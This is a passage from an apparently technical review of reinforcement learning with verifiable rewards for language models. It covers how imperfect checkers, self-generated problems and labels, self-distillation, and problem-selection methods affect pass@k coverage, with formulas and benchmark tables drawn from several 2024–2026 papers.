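Simple counts of problems gained and lost cannot settle whether learning some problems damages others. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, tracked 1,024 training problems with 64 attempts each. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. Chance alone could produce similar numbers. If about 500 of the problems had a fixed success rate of 1 in 64, roughly 116 would switch in each direction between two tests without any training.

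The best control would remove the shared weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) did this with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems from a judge that also accepted certain wrong answers. When all the problems shared one set of weights, a wrong answer did better if the judge accepted it on more problems. When each problem had its own parameters but started from the same probabilities, the number of problems no longer made a difference.

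Researchers could approximate that control in a language model by freezing the base model and giving each group of problems its own small set of added weights. In a second copy, they would train one shared set on all groups, with the same number of rollouts per problem. They would estimate the success rate on every training problem from thousands of fresh attempts. If coverage fell only in the copy with shared weights, interference between groups would be the cause. If it fell equally in both, the cause would be within the groups. If the shared copy solved more of the hard problems, positive transfer would outweigh the damage.

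A further test would be to predict the damage before training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that gradient similarities in its 3B model barely changed during reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, similarities measured before training should show which problems the model will get worse at. The prediction would have to account for the optimiser, because the influence formula assumes plain gradient steps, while most training uses methods such as Adam that rescale the update to each weight.

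## What changes when the model judges answers or sets problems itself

In most of the experiments so far, people supplied the problems and the correct answers, and the model supplied only its attempts. Developers would like to rely less on that help, because few subjects outside mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels. At the lowest, people judge every answer. The next levels use reusable checkers, then rewards that need no human evaluation, and then models that also produce their own problems. At the highest, the model, the judge and the problems all develop together, and they may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates.

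As the filter on training data weakens, the model generally gets less information from outside itself. An answer key rejects every wrong final answer, but an imperfect checker accepts some. A model that judges its own work is likely to accept the mistakes it rates as convincing, and training without a filter accepts everything.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the model's correct answers to a problem and a share b of its wrong ones. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the success rate in the next round is

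new p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With an answer key, b is zero, so the success rate can only rise. With an imperfect checker, the success rate falls whenever b is larger than a, meaning that the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. A checker that is usually right can still do this on problems where a common wrong answer looks more convincing than the rare correct one. If it accepts 40% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a success rate of 0.05 drops to 0.007 after three rounds, and pass@64 drops from 96% to 34%.

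Song, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Mind the Gap* (December 2024). They had base models judge their own answers, trained the models on the answers that passed, and repeated the process. Their main measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. On GSM8K, 53.2% of Qwen-1.5-7B's answers were right, compared with 57.2% of those it accepted after reasoning about them, a gap of about 4 points.

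The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7B model, pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k. When the researchers judged its answers against the true answers instead, pass@k no longer fell at large k, but it still fell when they used the 72B model as the judge. They concluded that on some questions the model had settled on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

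How much a model can learn from its own judgement also depends on the task. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, probably because recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models could usefully check their own work, but checking helped them a great deal. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct.

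These models are weak by current standards, and the comparison of judges used only one model and one dataset. But it changed little besides the judge, so it is good evidence that accepting wrong answers can reduce coverage.

### Why true answers are not always enough

Even when training used true answers, Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell in RLVR, and Wu and colleagues found that text diversity fell. The text diversity result does not conflict with *Mind the Gap*, because a model's correct solutions can become more alike without changing pass@k.

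The RLVR result is harder to reconcile because both studies measured pass@k. One difference is that Song, Zhang and colleagues trained for only a few rounds of filtered fine-tuning, while most of the loss in the RLVR run came after step 150.

The update rules differ too. If filtered fine-tuning fully fits the accepted answers, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, apart from sampling noise. GRPO tends to favour correct answers that are already likely, and its penalties for wrong answers can also affect the model's answers to other problems.

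The choice of problems may also matter. Even small models can solve most GSM8K problems given enough attempts, so there is less coverage to lose than on competition problems. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the self-judged loop did lose coverage on GSM8K. Most likely, wrong answers that the judge accepts are one cause of narrowing, and an answer key removes that cause but not the sharpening and interference described earlier.

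### Selection towards a single target

A judge can also narrow a model by always keeping the outputs closest to one target, even if it never accepts anything wrong. Qiao, Du and colleagues proved a theorem about this in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (June 2026). Their motivating examples were organisations such as hospitals and banks, which might have to judge generated data against their own small, unrepresentative records.

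Their theoretical model is a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each round draws new samples from the curve, keeps a fixed share closest to the target, adds these to all the data from earlier rounds, and fits a new curve to the whole pool. Without selection, keeping the old data prevents collapse, and with 200 samples per round the average variance settles at about 99% of its original value. With selection, the centre of the curve moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool.

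In a simple case where the target is at the centre of the curve, keeping the closest half of the samples leaves only 14% of the full curve's variance. Ignoring sampling error, the remaining variance is as follows:

| Rounds | Training only on the latest selection | Training on all data kept so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 32% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 14% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2% |

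Old data slow the decline but do not stop it, because the judge always rejects half of the new samples, however similar they become. Checking against an answer key uses a fixed standard, so it rejects nothing once every answer is correct. The theorem is therefore more relevant to loops that rank answers and keep the top tenth, or those closest to a reference solution, than to ordinary RLVR.

Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for ten rounds and measured recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover. On one dataset, random selection gave a recall of 0.48, while three methods that used a local reference gave 0.35 to 0.47. On the other two datasets, those methods did at least as well as random selection, so the harm was less general than one might expect from the theorem. Building a shared reference from ten separate collections gave the highest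 recall on all three datasets.

### Training without a judge

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked in February 2026 what happens when a model trains on unfiltered output mixed with fresh real data. They analysed a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each next token by counting. A share α of each round's data comes fresh from the true source, and the rest comes from the latest model. The expected squared error in round t is

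R_t = (n₀ / n_t) R₀ + (1 − 1/n_t)(1 − α)² R_(t−1)

where n_t is the number of samples in that round. The first term comes from the limited size of the new sample, and the second is error that passes on from the previous model.

With 1,000 samples in every round and no fresh data, the model ends up always choosing the same token, so its error reaches 1,000 times the initial value. The error settles at 5.2 times the initial value if 10% of the data are fresh, and at 1.3 times if half are. With a fixed sample size, no later model does better than the first on average.

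The number of samples must also grow for the model to improve. If it doubles every round and 10% of the samples are fresh, the error first rises by 31%, falls below its initial value in the fifth round, and is about a third of that value by the tenth. But by then the model is training on about 100,000 fresh samples, which alone would have cut the error to around 1% of its initial value. The generated data therefore reduce the improvement that the fresh data produce, so the result is most useful to developers who cannot tell the two apart, as with text from the web. It does not show that RLVR needs fresh problems, because an answer key also brings in outside information.

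An experiment with full-sized language models supports the same conclusion. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, published at the EACL conference, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on their own text for several rounds, and also tried different prompts and data filters. Simple recursive training improved neither the models' ability to predict text nor their scores on other tasks, whatever the model size. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-improvement depends on the outside knowledge that people build into the process. Their evidence concerns general text, where the model gets no signal that one passage is better than another, so it is weak evidence about loops that check answers.

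### A teacher that has seen one correct answer

In on-policy self-distillation, attempts can still be checked against an answer key, but the model itself provides the detailed feedback. The model makes several attempts at a problem. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem and one of the correct attempts. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

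The teacher favours answers that resemble the one it has seen, and that one is most likely to use the model's most common method. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the ideal result for a teacher that does not change during training:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(average log(teacher probability / base probability) / (1 + β))

The average is over the correct answers the teacher might see, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and that showing the teacher either one triples that answer's probability and halves the other's. The teacher sees the likelier answer two times out of three. The ratio of their probabilities then grows from 2 to 3.6 without a KL penalty, and to 2.7 with β = 1. Under the exact optimum for ordinary rewards, it would stay at 2. Self-distillation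 can therefore favour narrowing even when training reaches its optimum, whereas ordinary RLVR with a KL penalty narrows because training falls short of its optimum.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through small networks. Several chains of points led out from a starting point, and more than one chain led to a target. The points in each chain had names from a single category, such as birds or fruit. Some training routes had 11 points and others had 15, so a model could do well by learning only the short ones. A harder test cut the chains leading to one of the two targets, which left fewer routes that worked.

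The self-distilled model did well with one attempt, and on larger networks it had the best pass@1 of the methods tested. But more attempts improved its results only slightly, and it failed the harder test completely. Over 64 attempts per network, it used the fewest categories. Giving the teacher more varied correct answers from other models did not restore the student's variety.

The same trade-off appeared on science questions. With self-distillation, Qwen3-8B scored higher than with GRPO on pass@1 (72.7% versus 71.9%) but lower on pass@16 (78.7% versus 83.6%). The pass@16 gap may exaggerate the loss, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that switches between options can guess correctly within 16 attempts. The path-finding result is stronger evidence because the researchers counted the routes directly.

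### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

When a model also writes the problems, narrowing can affect what it practises as well as how it answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to set and solve programming tasks. To set a task, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the true output. The model then has to work out the program, input or output from the other two. People supply no tasks or answers, but Python still provides an outside check that doesn't share the model's mistakes. Two 7B models trained this way gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, although they had practised only on code.

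In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also removed the outside judge. They made two copies of a model: a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

Both systems reward the model for setting problems of suitable difficulty. In *R-Zero*, the reward is 1 − 2|m − 0.5|, where m is the share of answers that match the most common one. In *Absolute Zero*, it is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. If the solver makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, that reward averages (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares the two rewards for the three example problems, assuming for *R-Zero* that m equals the success rate.

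| Success rate | *R-Zero* reward | *Absolute Zero* reward, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

The *Absolute Zero* reward is highest on average for problems with a success rate of about 0.26. Harder problems earn more if the model solves them at least once, but very hard ones often produce no success in eight attempts and earn nothing.

Rewards like these counteract filtered fine-tuning's bias towards easy problems. As the solver masters one kind of problem, the reward for setting it falls, so the challenger has to set other kinds. If the solver starts to forget a skill, the reward for setting problems that need it rises again. Problems with a success rate near 50% also almost always give GRPO a training signal. These rewards don't protect a skill that the solver has lost completely, because a problem it always gets wrong in the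 same way counts as easy in *R-Zero* and earns no reward in *Absolute Zero*.

The rewards also don't depend on subject matter, so a challenger could keep setting variations of one question that the solver happens to answer inconsistently. *Absolute Zero* shows the model some of its earlier tasks and instructs it to produce something different. *R-Zero* groups questions that share many word sequences and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the batch is nearly the same question, each copy loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 49.1 to 45.8. However, the penalty compares only questions in the same batch, and a challenger can avoid it by changing the wording.

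### What happened to the problems and labels

Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the challenger's questions at each of three stages, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. They also gave each set to the solver from step 15 to see whether the questions were getting harder.

| Training steps | Labels that were correct | Step-15 solver's accuracy on the new questions | Qwen3-4B-Base, average mathematics score |
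|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 59% | 48.1 |
| 30 | 69% | 53% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63% | 47% | 49.1 |
| 60 | not measured | not measured | 46.5 |

The untrained model scored 42.6, so most of the loop's gain remained after the drop at step 60. A 0.6B model reached its best score at step 15, which suggests larger models can keep improving for longer.

The fall in label accuracy is too large to be chance, although GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on the harder questions too. The method also makes such a fall likely, because the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's answers are evenly split, which is when the most common answer is least trustworthy. *R-Zero* reduces this problem by training the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. Removing this filter lowered the average general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. It is unclear whether bad labels caused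 the later decline, because the model was still improving while label accuracy fell to 63%.

The questions also became less varied. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran *R-Zero* and measured the variety of two-word sequences in its questions. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but the questions were becoming much longer, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. The researchers believe the extra length also explains most of the increase in difficulty.

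Their own system, R-Few, shows the challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and includes human examples in the solver's training. The variety and length of the challenger's questions stayed stable. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Human-written examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| None (*R-Zero*) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
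| About 2,300 (R-Few) | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| About 11,600 (R-Few) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| About 232,000 (General-Reasoner) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A small amount of outside material seems to help a lot, especially for the larger model. But R-Few also chooses the solver's problems differently and gives the challenger some initial supervised training. Yu and colleagues tested R-Few without these features but never removed only the human examples, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from those examples.

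### Successors in 2026

Later systems keep much of this design and try to improve its training signals. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to write and answer questions that require searching for information, so the search results add facts the model may not know. *Video-Zero* (2026) keeps a question about a video only if 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, which removes some of the least reliable labels. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

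Other proposals change what the challenger aims for. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This may uncover weaknesses that a single solver would miss, but the labels may be less reliable, because at most one of the solvers' conflicting answers can be right. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a diagnosis of the model's weaknesses to guide new questions, while keeping the reward that peaks at 50% agreement and the penalty for repetition. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that uncertainty is often a poor guide for teaching a model to use tools, because a question can confuse the solver without requiring a tool.

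*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that smaller models often stop improving after a few rounds. It suggests the two roles may settle into a balance near the limit of the model's ability. If so, keeping every problem at medium difficulty would not guarantee continued progress, because the challenger might run out of new kinds of problem to set.

### How much outside information is enough

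*R-Zero* takes both its problems and its labels from the model, so its decline could come from either. Researchers could separate the two possible causes with four runs from the same starting model. Two would use problems written by people, and two would use the model's own. Within each pair, one run would train on true answers and the other on the model's most common answers. Running programs in Python or verifying theorems with a proof checker would provide true answers even for problems the model wrote.

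The runs should continue well beyond step 60, with regular tests of pass@1 and pass@256 on a fixed set of outside problems. If only the runs with majority labels declined, better judging would be the priority. If training on the model's own problems led to a decline even with true answers, the loop would need new subject matter from outside. Researchers should count the skills that the new problems require, because a count of word sequences can rise just because the questions get longer.

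Researchers could do further runs with true answers for 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 100% of the problems, to find the smallest share that keeps coverage from falling. These runs should include models of several sizes, since a stronger model may need fewer true answers. For each size, researchers could also publish how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers at every level of difficulty. Developers could then use the formula for imperfect checkers to predict which problems the model will get worse at, and reserve their limited supply of true answers for those.

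## Preserving breadth by choosing which problems to train on

A developer with an answer key and a fixed set of problems can still decide how much the model practises each one. The methods that need the least compute rearrange answers the model has already written. Others draw extra samples on hard problems, skip problems the model has mastered, or show the model part of a solution. The more a method adds to the basic training loop, the harder it is to tell whether its gains came from better balance across problems.

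### Capping, repeating and resampling

Guo and colleagues tried three simple changes to filtered fine-tuning. A cap limits each problem to four correct answers. Repetition duplicates each solved problem's correct answers until there are as many as the samples drawn for it. If two of eight samples are correct, each appears four times. Failure-weighted resampling draws one more sample for every failure in the first batch.

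For the three example problems from earlier, with eight samples each, the average shares of the training data would be as follows.

| Success rate | Plain loop | Cap of four | Repetition | Failure-weighted resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% | 51% | 43% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 44% | 43% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 5% | 14% | 5% |

Repetition changes the balance most, but it adds no new solutions and cannot help with problems for which the model produced no correct answers. In the geometry experiments, with 16 samples, it cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6%. The original data were spread fairly evenly over the five levels, so most of the remaining imbalance must come from hard problems the model never solved.

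Failure-weighted resampling can find new solutions, but slowly. The hardest problem in the example would get 7.6 extra attempts on average, which would yield 0.38 correct answers. Its chance of having at least one correct answer would rise from 34% to 56%.

The table gives the average final accuracy on three benchmarks after five rounds. Guided resampling is a fourth method, described below.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, 8 samples | Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 8 samples | InternVL2.5-4B, 16 samples |
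|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Cap of four | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Repetition | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| Failure-weighted resampling | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided resampling | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Only repetition and guided resampling beat the plain loop in all four settings. Capping and failure-weighted resampling both scored below it for InternVL2.5 with 16 samples. Capping throws answers away, and its success depended on the limit. For Qwen2-VL with 16 samples, a cap of two scored 41.56 and a cap of eight scored 41.86.

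Failure-weighted resampling needed about half as many extra samples as doubling the samples for every problem. With eight initial samples, it did better than the plain loop with 16 for Qwen2-VL, but slightly worse for InternVL2.5. Repetition needs no extra samples, but it lengthens training. In the three-problem example, the model would train on about 19 answers instead of 12.

These scores come from the one answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. They show that rebalancing can raise accuracy, but they don't show whether it preserves coverage.

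### Hints and partial solutions

Guided resampling, as Guo and colleagues used it, takes a correct solution the model has already written, cuts it into steps, and has the model finish it again from different points. This produces new endings with little computation and no outside solutions, but it needs at least one correct solution from the model. The result also depended on the number of steps. The score of 43.94 came from cutting solutions into four steps, while two steps gave 42.31 and eight gave 41.80.

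Ding and colleagues wanted to help with problems that the model had not solved at all. Whenever fewer than half of a model's answers to a problem were correct, they let it try up to eight more times with one of four kinds of help:

- the correct final answer
- the complete worked solution from the dataset
- comments on the model's failed attempt from a stronger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, which also saw the worked solution
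- the first steps of the worked solution, with more steps revealed after each failure.

Training then used the successful answers without the hints. The table gives average accuracy on AQuA (a set of multiple-choice algebra questions), GSM8K and MATH. The first two columns give the total number of samples and the share of training problems solved, both for Llama3-8B.

| Method | Samples | Problems solved | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mistral-7B |
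|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 21.5 | 36.9 | 52.2 | 25.2 |
| Up to 64 extra attempts | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 23.7 | 38.2 | 54.0 | 28.2 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 23.8 | 37.6 | 52.4 | 28.3 |
| Final answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 23.4 | 38.7 | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Worked solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 24.3 | 39.1 | 53.7 | 29.1 |
| Stronger model's comments | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 25.0 | 39.3 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
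| First steps | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 25.9 | 41.6 | 55.0 | 31.2 |

Revealing the first steps of a solution gave the best average for three of the four models, although the models solved fewer problems with this hint than with any of the other three kinds. Models shown the complete solution more often skipped steps in their own answers. With a partial solution, the model has to do the rest of the reasoning itself, which may produce better training examples.

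Hints add outside information that extra attempts do not, because a worked solution contains the missing steps. The comparison with extra attempts therefore shows that hints save samples, but it does not show that better balance caused the higher accuracy.

The gains on hard problems were also smaller than the average gains. On MATH, the plain loop lowered Llama3-8B's score from 15.0% to 11.7%, and partial solutions brought it to 15.5%, only 0.5 points above where it started.

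### Skipping problems the model can already answer

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen et al.) proposes SELF, a method that has the model write its most likely answer to each problem, then trains it only on the problems where that answer is wrong.

SELF also adds the forward KL penalty described earlier. In practice, this is a small amount of supervised training on the base model's answers, including the wrong ones.

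The table shows results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and Minerva. "Large k" means 1,024 attempts on the AIME sets and 256 on the others.

| Model | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: SELF | Large k: base | Large k: GRPO | Large k: SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
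| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 63.0 |

SELF had better coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and better than the base model in nine. It lost at most one point of average pass@1. Generating an extra answer for each problem took time, but training on fewer problems saved about as much time in the updates.

These results do not separate the effect of skipping problems from the effect of the penalty. Skipping problems also means fewer updates in the same number of steps, and a model usually loses less breadth when it has changed less. Comparing SELF with an earlier GRPO checkpoint with the same pass@1 would test whether this explains the results.

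### Weighting problems by their remaining value

Bayesian Boundary Gating, from Chen and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no test with a weight based on their overtraining argument. Training reveals only m successes in n rollouts, not p itself, so the method averages the earlier rate, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), over the possible values of p. If all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability density of p after those rollouts is proportional to p^m (1 − p)^(n − m), which is a Beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and n − m + 1. The expected value of a small improvement is then

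u(m) = k × ∫ p^m (1 − p)^(n − m + k − 1) dp / ∫ p^m (1 − p)^(n − m) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b. The factorials mostly cancel, leaving

u(0) = k(n + 1) / (n + k)

u(m) = u(m − 1) × (n − m + 1) / (n − m + k)

With n = 8 and k = 256, these formulas give the earlier values of 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one and 0.007 after two.

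The method multiplies each problem's update by this value and drops the problem if the value is less than 1% of the sum of the values for all possible numbers of successes. The reported runs used k = 16, for which the values are 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 after zero, one, two and three successes. Only problems with at most three successes in eight therefore contributed. This cutoff is less strict than the argument that one success is enough would imply.

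### Learning from a problem with no successes

GRPO gets no signal when every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues instead give each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group. Training then makes those answers less likely, and some of their probability may shift to a correct answer the model has not yet sampled.

In the simple softmax model, penalizing a wrong answer does not reliably make the correct answer more likely. Suppose wrong answer A has a probability of 60%, wrong answer B has 30%, the correct answer has 1%, and many other wrong answers share the remaining 9%. One gradient step of size 1 against A raises the correct answer to 1.11%, but also raises B to 45%. The same step against B lowers the correct answer to 0.75%, because A gains more probability than B loses. Averaging the update over all the wrong answers the model might sample would raise the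 correct answer to only about 1.01%.

In this model, suppressing errors on a nearly impossible problem makes very slow progress. Progress is somewhat faster at a success rate of 0.05, though eight rollouts on such a problem still all fail about two times in three. With 32 rollouts, all would fail only 19% of the time, but each step would need four times as many samples.

Suppressing wrong answers can also destabilise training. Nguyen and colleagues tried a form of REINFORCE that gave more weight to wrong answers, and average accuracy began to fall within 300 steps. They suspected that the updates were too noisy and that the probability taken from wrong answers had gone to meaningless text. Chen and colleagues reported no such breakdown with a similar scheme that cut the reward for correct answers to 0.3, but they used a different dataset and larger batches.

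### Stopping early or masking easy problems

The overtraining argument suggests two simpler remedies. Developers can stop training sooner or exclude problems on which most rollouts succeed (masking). Chen and colleagues compared both with Bayesian Boundary Gating, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 0.3 weighting throughout. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
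|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Stopped after 10 epochs | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Masking 8 of 8 correct | 76.2 / 94.4 | 36.5 / 77.6 | 32.6 / 80.2 | 9.2 / 60.0 |
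| Masking 6 or more correct | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Bayesian Boundary Gating was the only method in the table to match or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On three of them, its coverage was almost identical to the base model's. It gained ten points on AIME 2025, which amounts to three problems. GRPO had higher pass@1 on MATH-500 (77.5%), OlympiadBench (39.6%) and AIME 2025 (10.8%), beating Bayesian Boundary Gating by between about one and two and a half points.

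Stopping after five epochs took a quarter of the training and recovered about three-quarters of the coverage lost on OlympiadBench and half of the loss on MinervaMath. Masking problems with six or more successes did about as well on OlympiadBench and better on MinervaMath. Both methods reduced pass@1 on most benchmarks. Masking and gating still need rollouts from every problem, because whether to skip a problem depends on the model's attempts at it. Gating also draws extra problems to fill each batch, so it may use more rollouts than the runs it is compared with.

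### Bringing unsolved problems within reach

Weighting cannot supply an idea that the model lacks. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined problem selection with a small number of solutions from a teacher model. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and repeated the following steps for three rounds:

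1. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem, three times over, and sorted about 1,950 training problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success.
2. They chose 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts or not at all, favouring the easiest within each group. The teacher wrote a solution to each, including a check midway and a second approach, and the model trained on these solutions.
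3. They ran GRPO on a range of difficulties that included the hardest problems and usually some easier ones, so that enough groups contained both successes and failures.

The teacher's solutions are meant to lift a hard problem's success rate above zero, so that GRPO can then train the model on it. Near zero, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is about eight times the success rate, so even a small rise helps. In the next round, difficulty is measured again with the improved model. This resembles the rising threshold in self-paced learning, except that the teacher has to supply the missing solutions.

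The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Average coverage rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR, though with ordinary RLVR one model gained 14 points and another lost 15. Across the five models, the base versions failed 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. Curriculum training made 226 of these solvable, while 38 others stopped being solvable. That is about six gains for each loss, whereas Chen and colleagues found four losses for each gain after 20 epochs of ordinary RLVR.

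Several inconsistencies weaken this evidence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model's pass@256 scores imply about 53 unsolved test problems, but the paper's count is 86. For the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, pass@1 is 63.9% in one table but 46.1% in another, where 63.9% is the pass@2 score. For the trained Llama on AIME 2024, pass@256 is 60% in one of these tables and 50% in the other, and the lower figure is below the base model's 53.3%.

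The base models also scored surprisingly badly. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured 83.5% on the same benchmark with Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a fifth of the size. Cai and colleagues' test settings may have cut off long answers or rejected their format. If so, training on teacher solutions that reached a clearly marked answer could have raised both pass@1 and pass@256 without teaching the models new mathematics.

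### Withdrawing the hints

Zhu and Han ran a better-controlled test of whether unsolved problems can be useful. Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. Ordinary GRPO on the full set raised pass@8 on those 147 to only about 24% after 300 to 400 steps, with no further gain by step 1,200. This limits the curriculum view's claim that practice on easier problems will eventually make the hard ones solvable.

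Partial solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a much larger effect. Pass@8 on the 147 problems was 2.2% without help, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution and 85.4% with all of it. Zhu and Han kept 128 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 had solved and gradually withdrew the help. They capped the number of solution steps the model could see for each problem, and each time a problem came up, they showed a random number of steps from zero to the cap. If at least half of the rollouts succeeded with fewer steps than the cap, they permanently lowered the cap to that number.

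On a problem with an eight-step solution, the model initially gets no hint on one visit in nine. After it succeeds when given three of the steps, it gets no hint on one visit in four. The increase matters because practice with hints does not automatically improve performance without them.

Training on the 128 hard problems raised average pass@1 on nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 47.3% after 1,200 steps, while GRPO on all 2,000 problems raised it to 44.3%. The advantage was similar for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which scored 34.0% against 31.3%. Zhu and Han also report that their training raised AIME pass@k at every k up to 256.

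The two methods used the same number of steps and rollouts, not counting the initial screening and the teacher's work. But GRPO trained without teacher solutions. A run on all 2,000 problems with hints for the same 128 would show whether leaving out the easier problems helped.

### Costs and fair comparisons

The table compares the methods. Every method uses an answer key, so "outside information" means any information beyond the answer key. In the first four rows, pass@1 is the accuracy of the model's most likely answer.

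| Method | Compute compared with the ordinary loop | Outside information | Pass@1 | Coverage at large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | slightly less training | none | higher in 3 of 4 settings | not measured |
| Repetition | longer training | none | higher in 4 of 4 settings | not measured |
| Failure-weighted resampling | about half as many samples again | none | higher in 3 of 4 settings | not measured |
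| Hints (Ding and colleagues) | about a quarter to a half more samples | answers, solutions or a stronger model | higher average for all four models | not measured |
| SELF | about the same | none | within a point of GRPO | above GRPO in 12 of 12 cases |
| Stopping after 5 epochs | a quarter | none | 0.6 to 2.9 points lower | recovers part of the loss |
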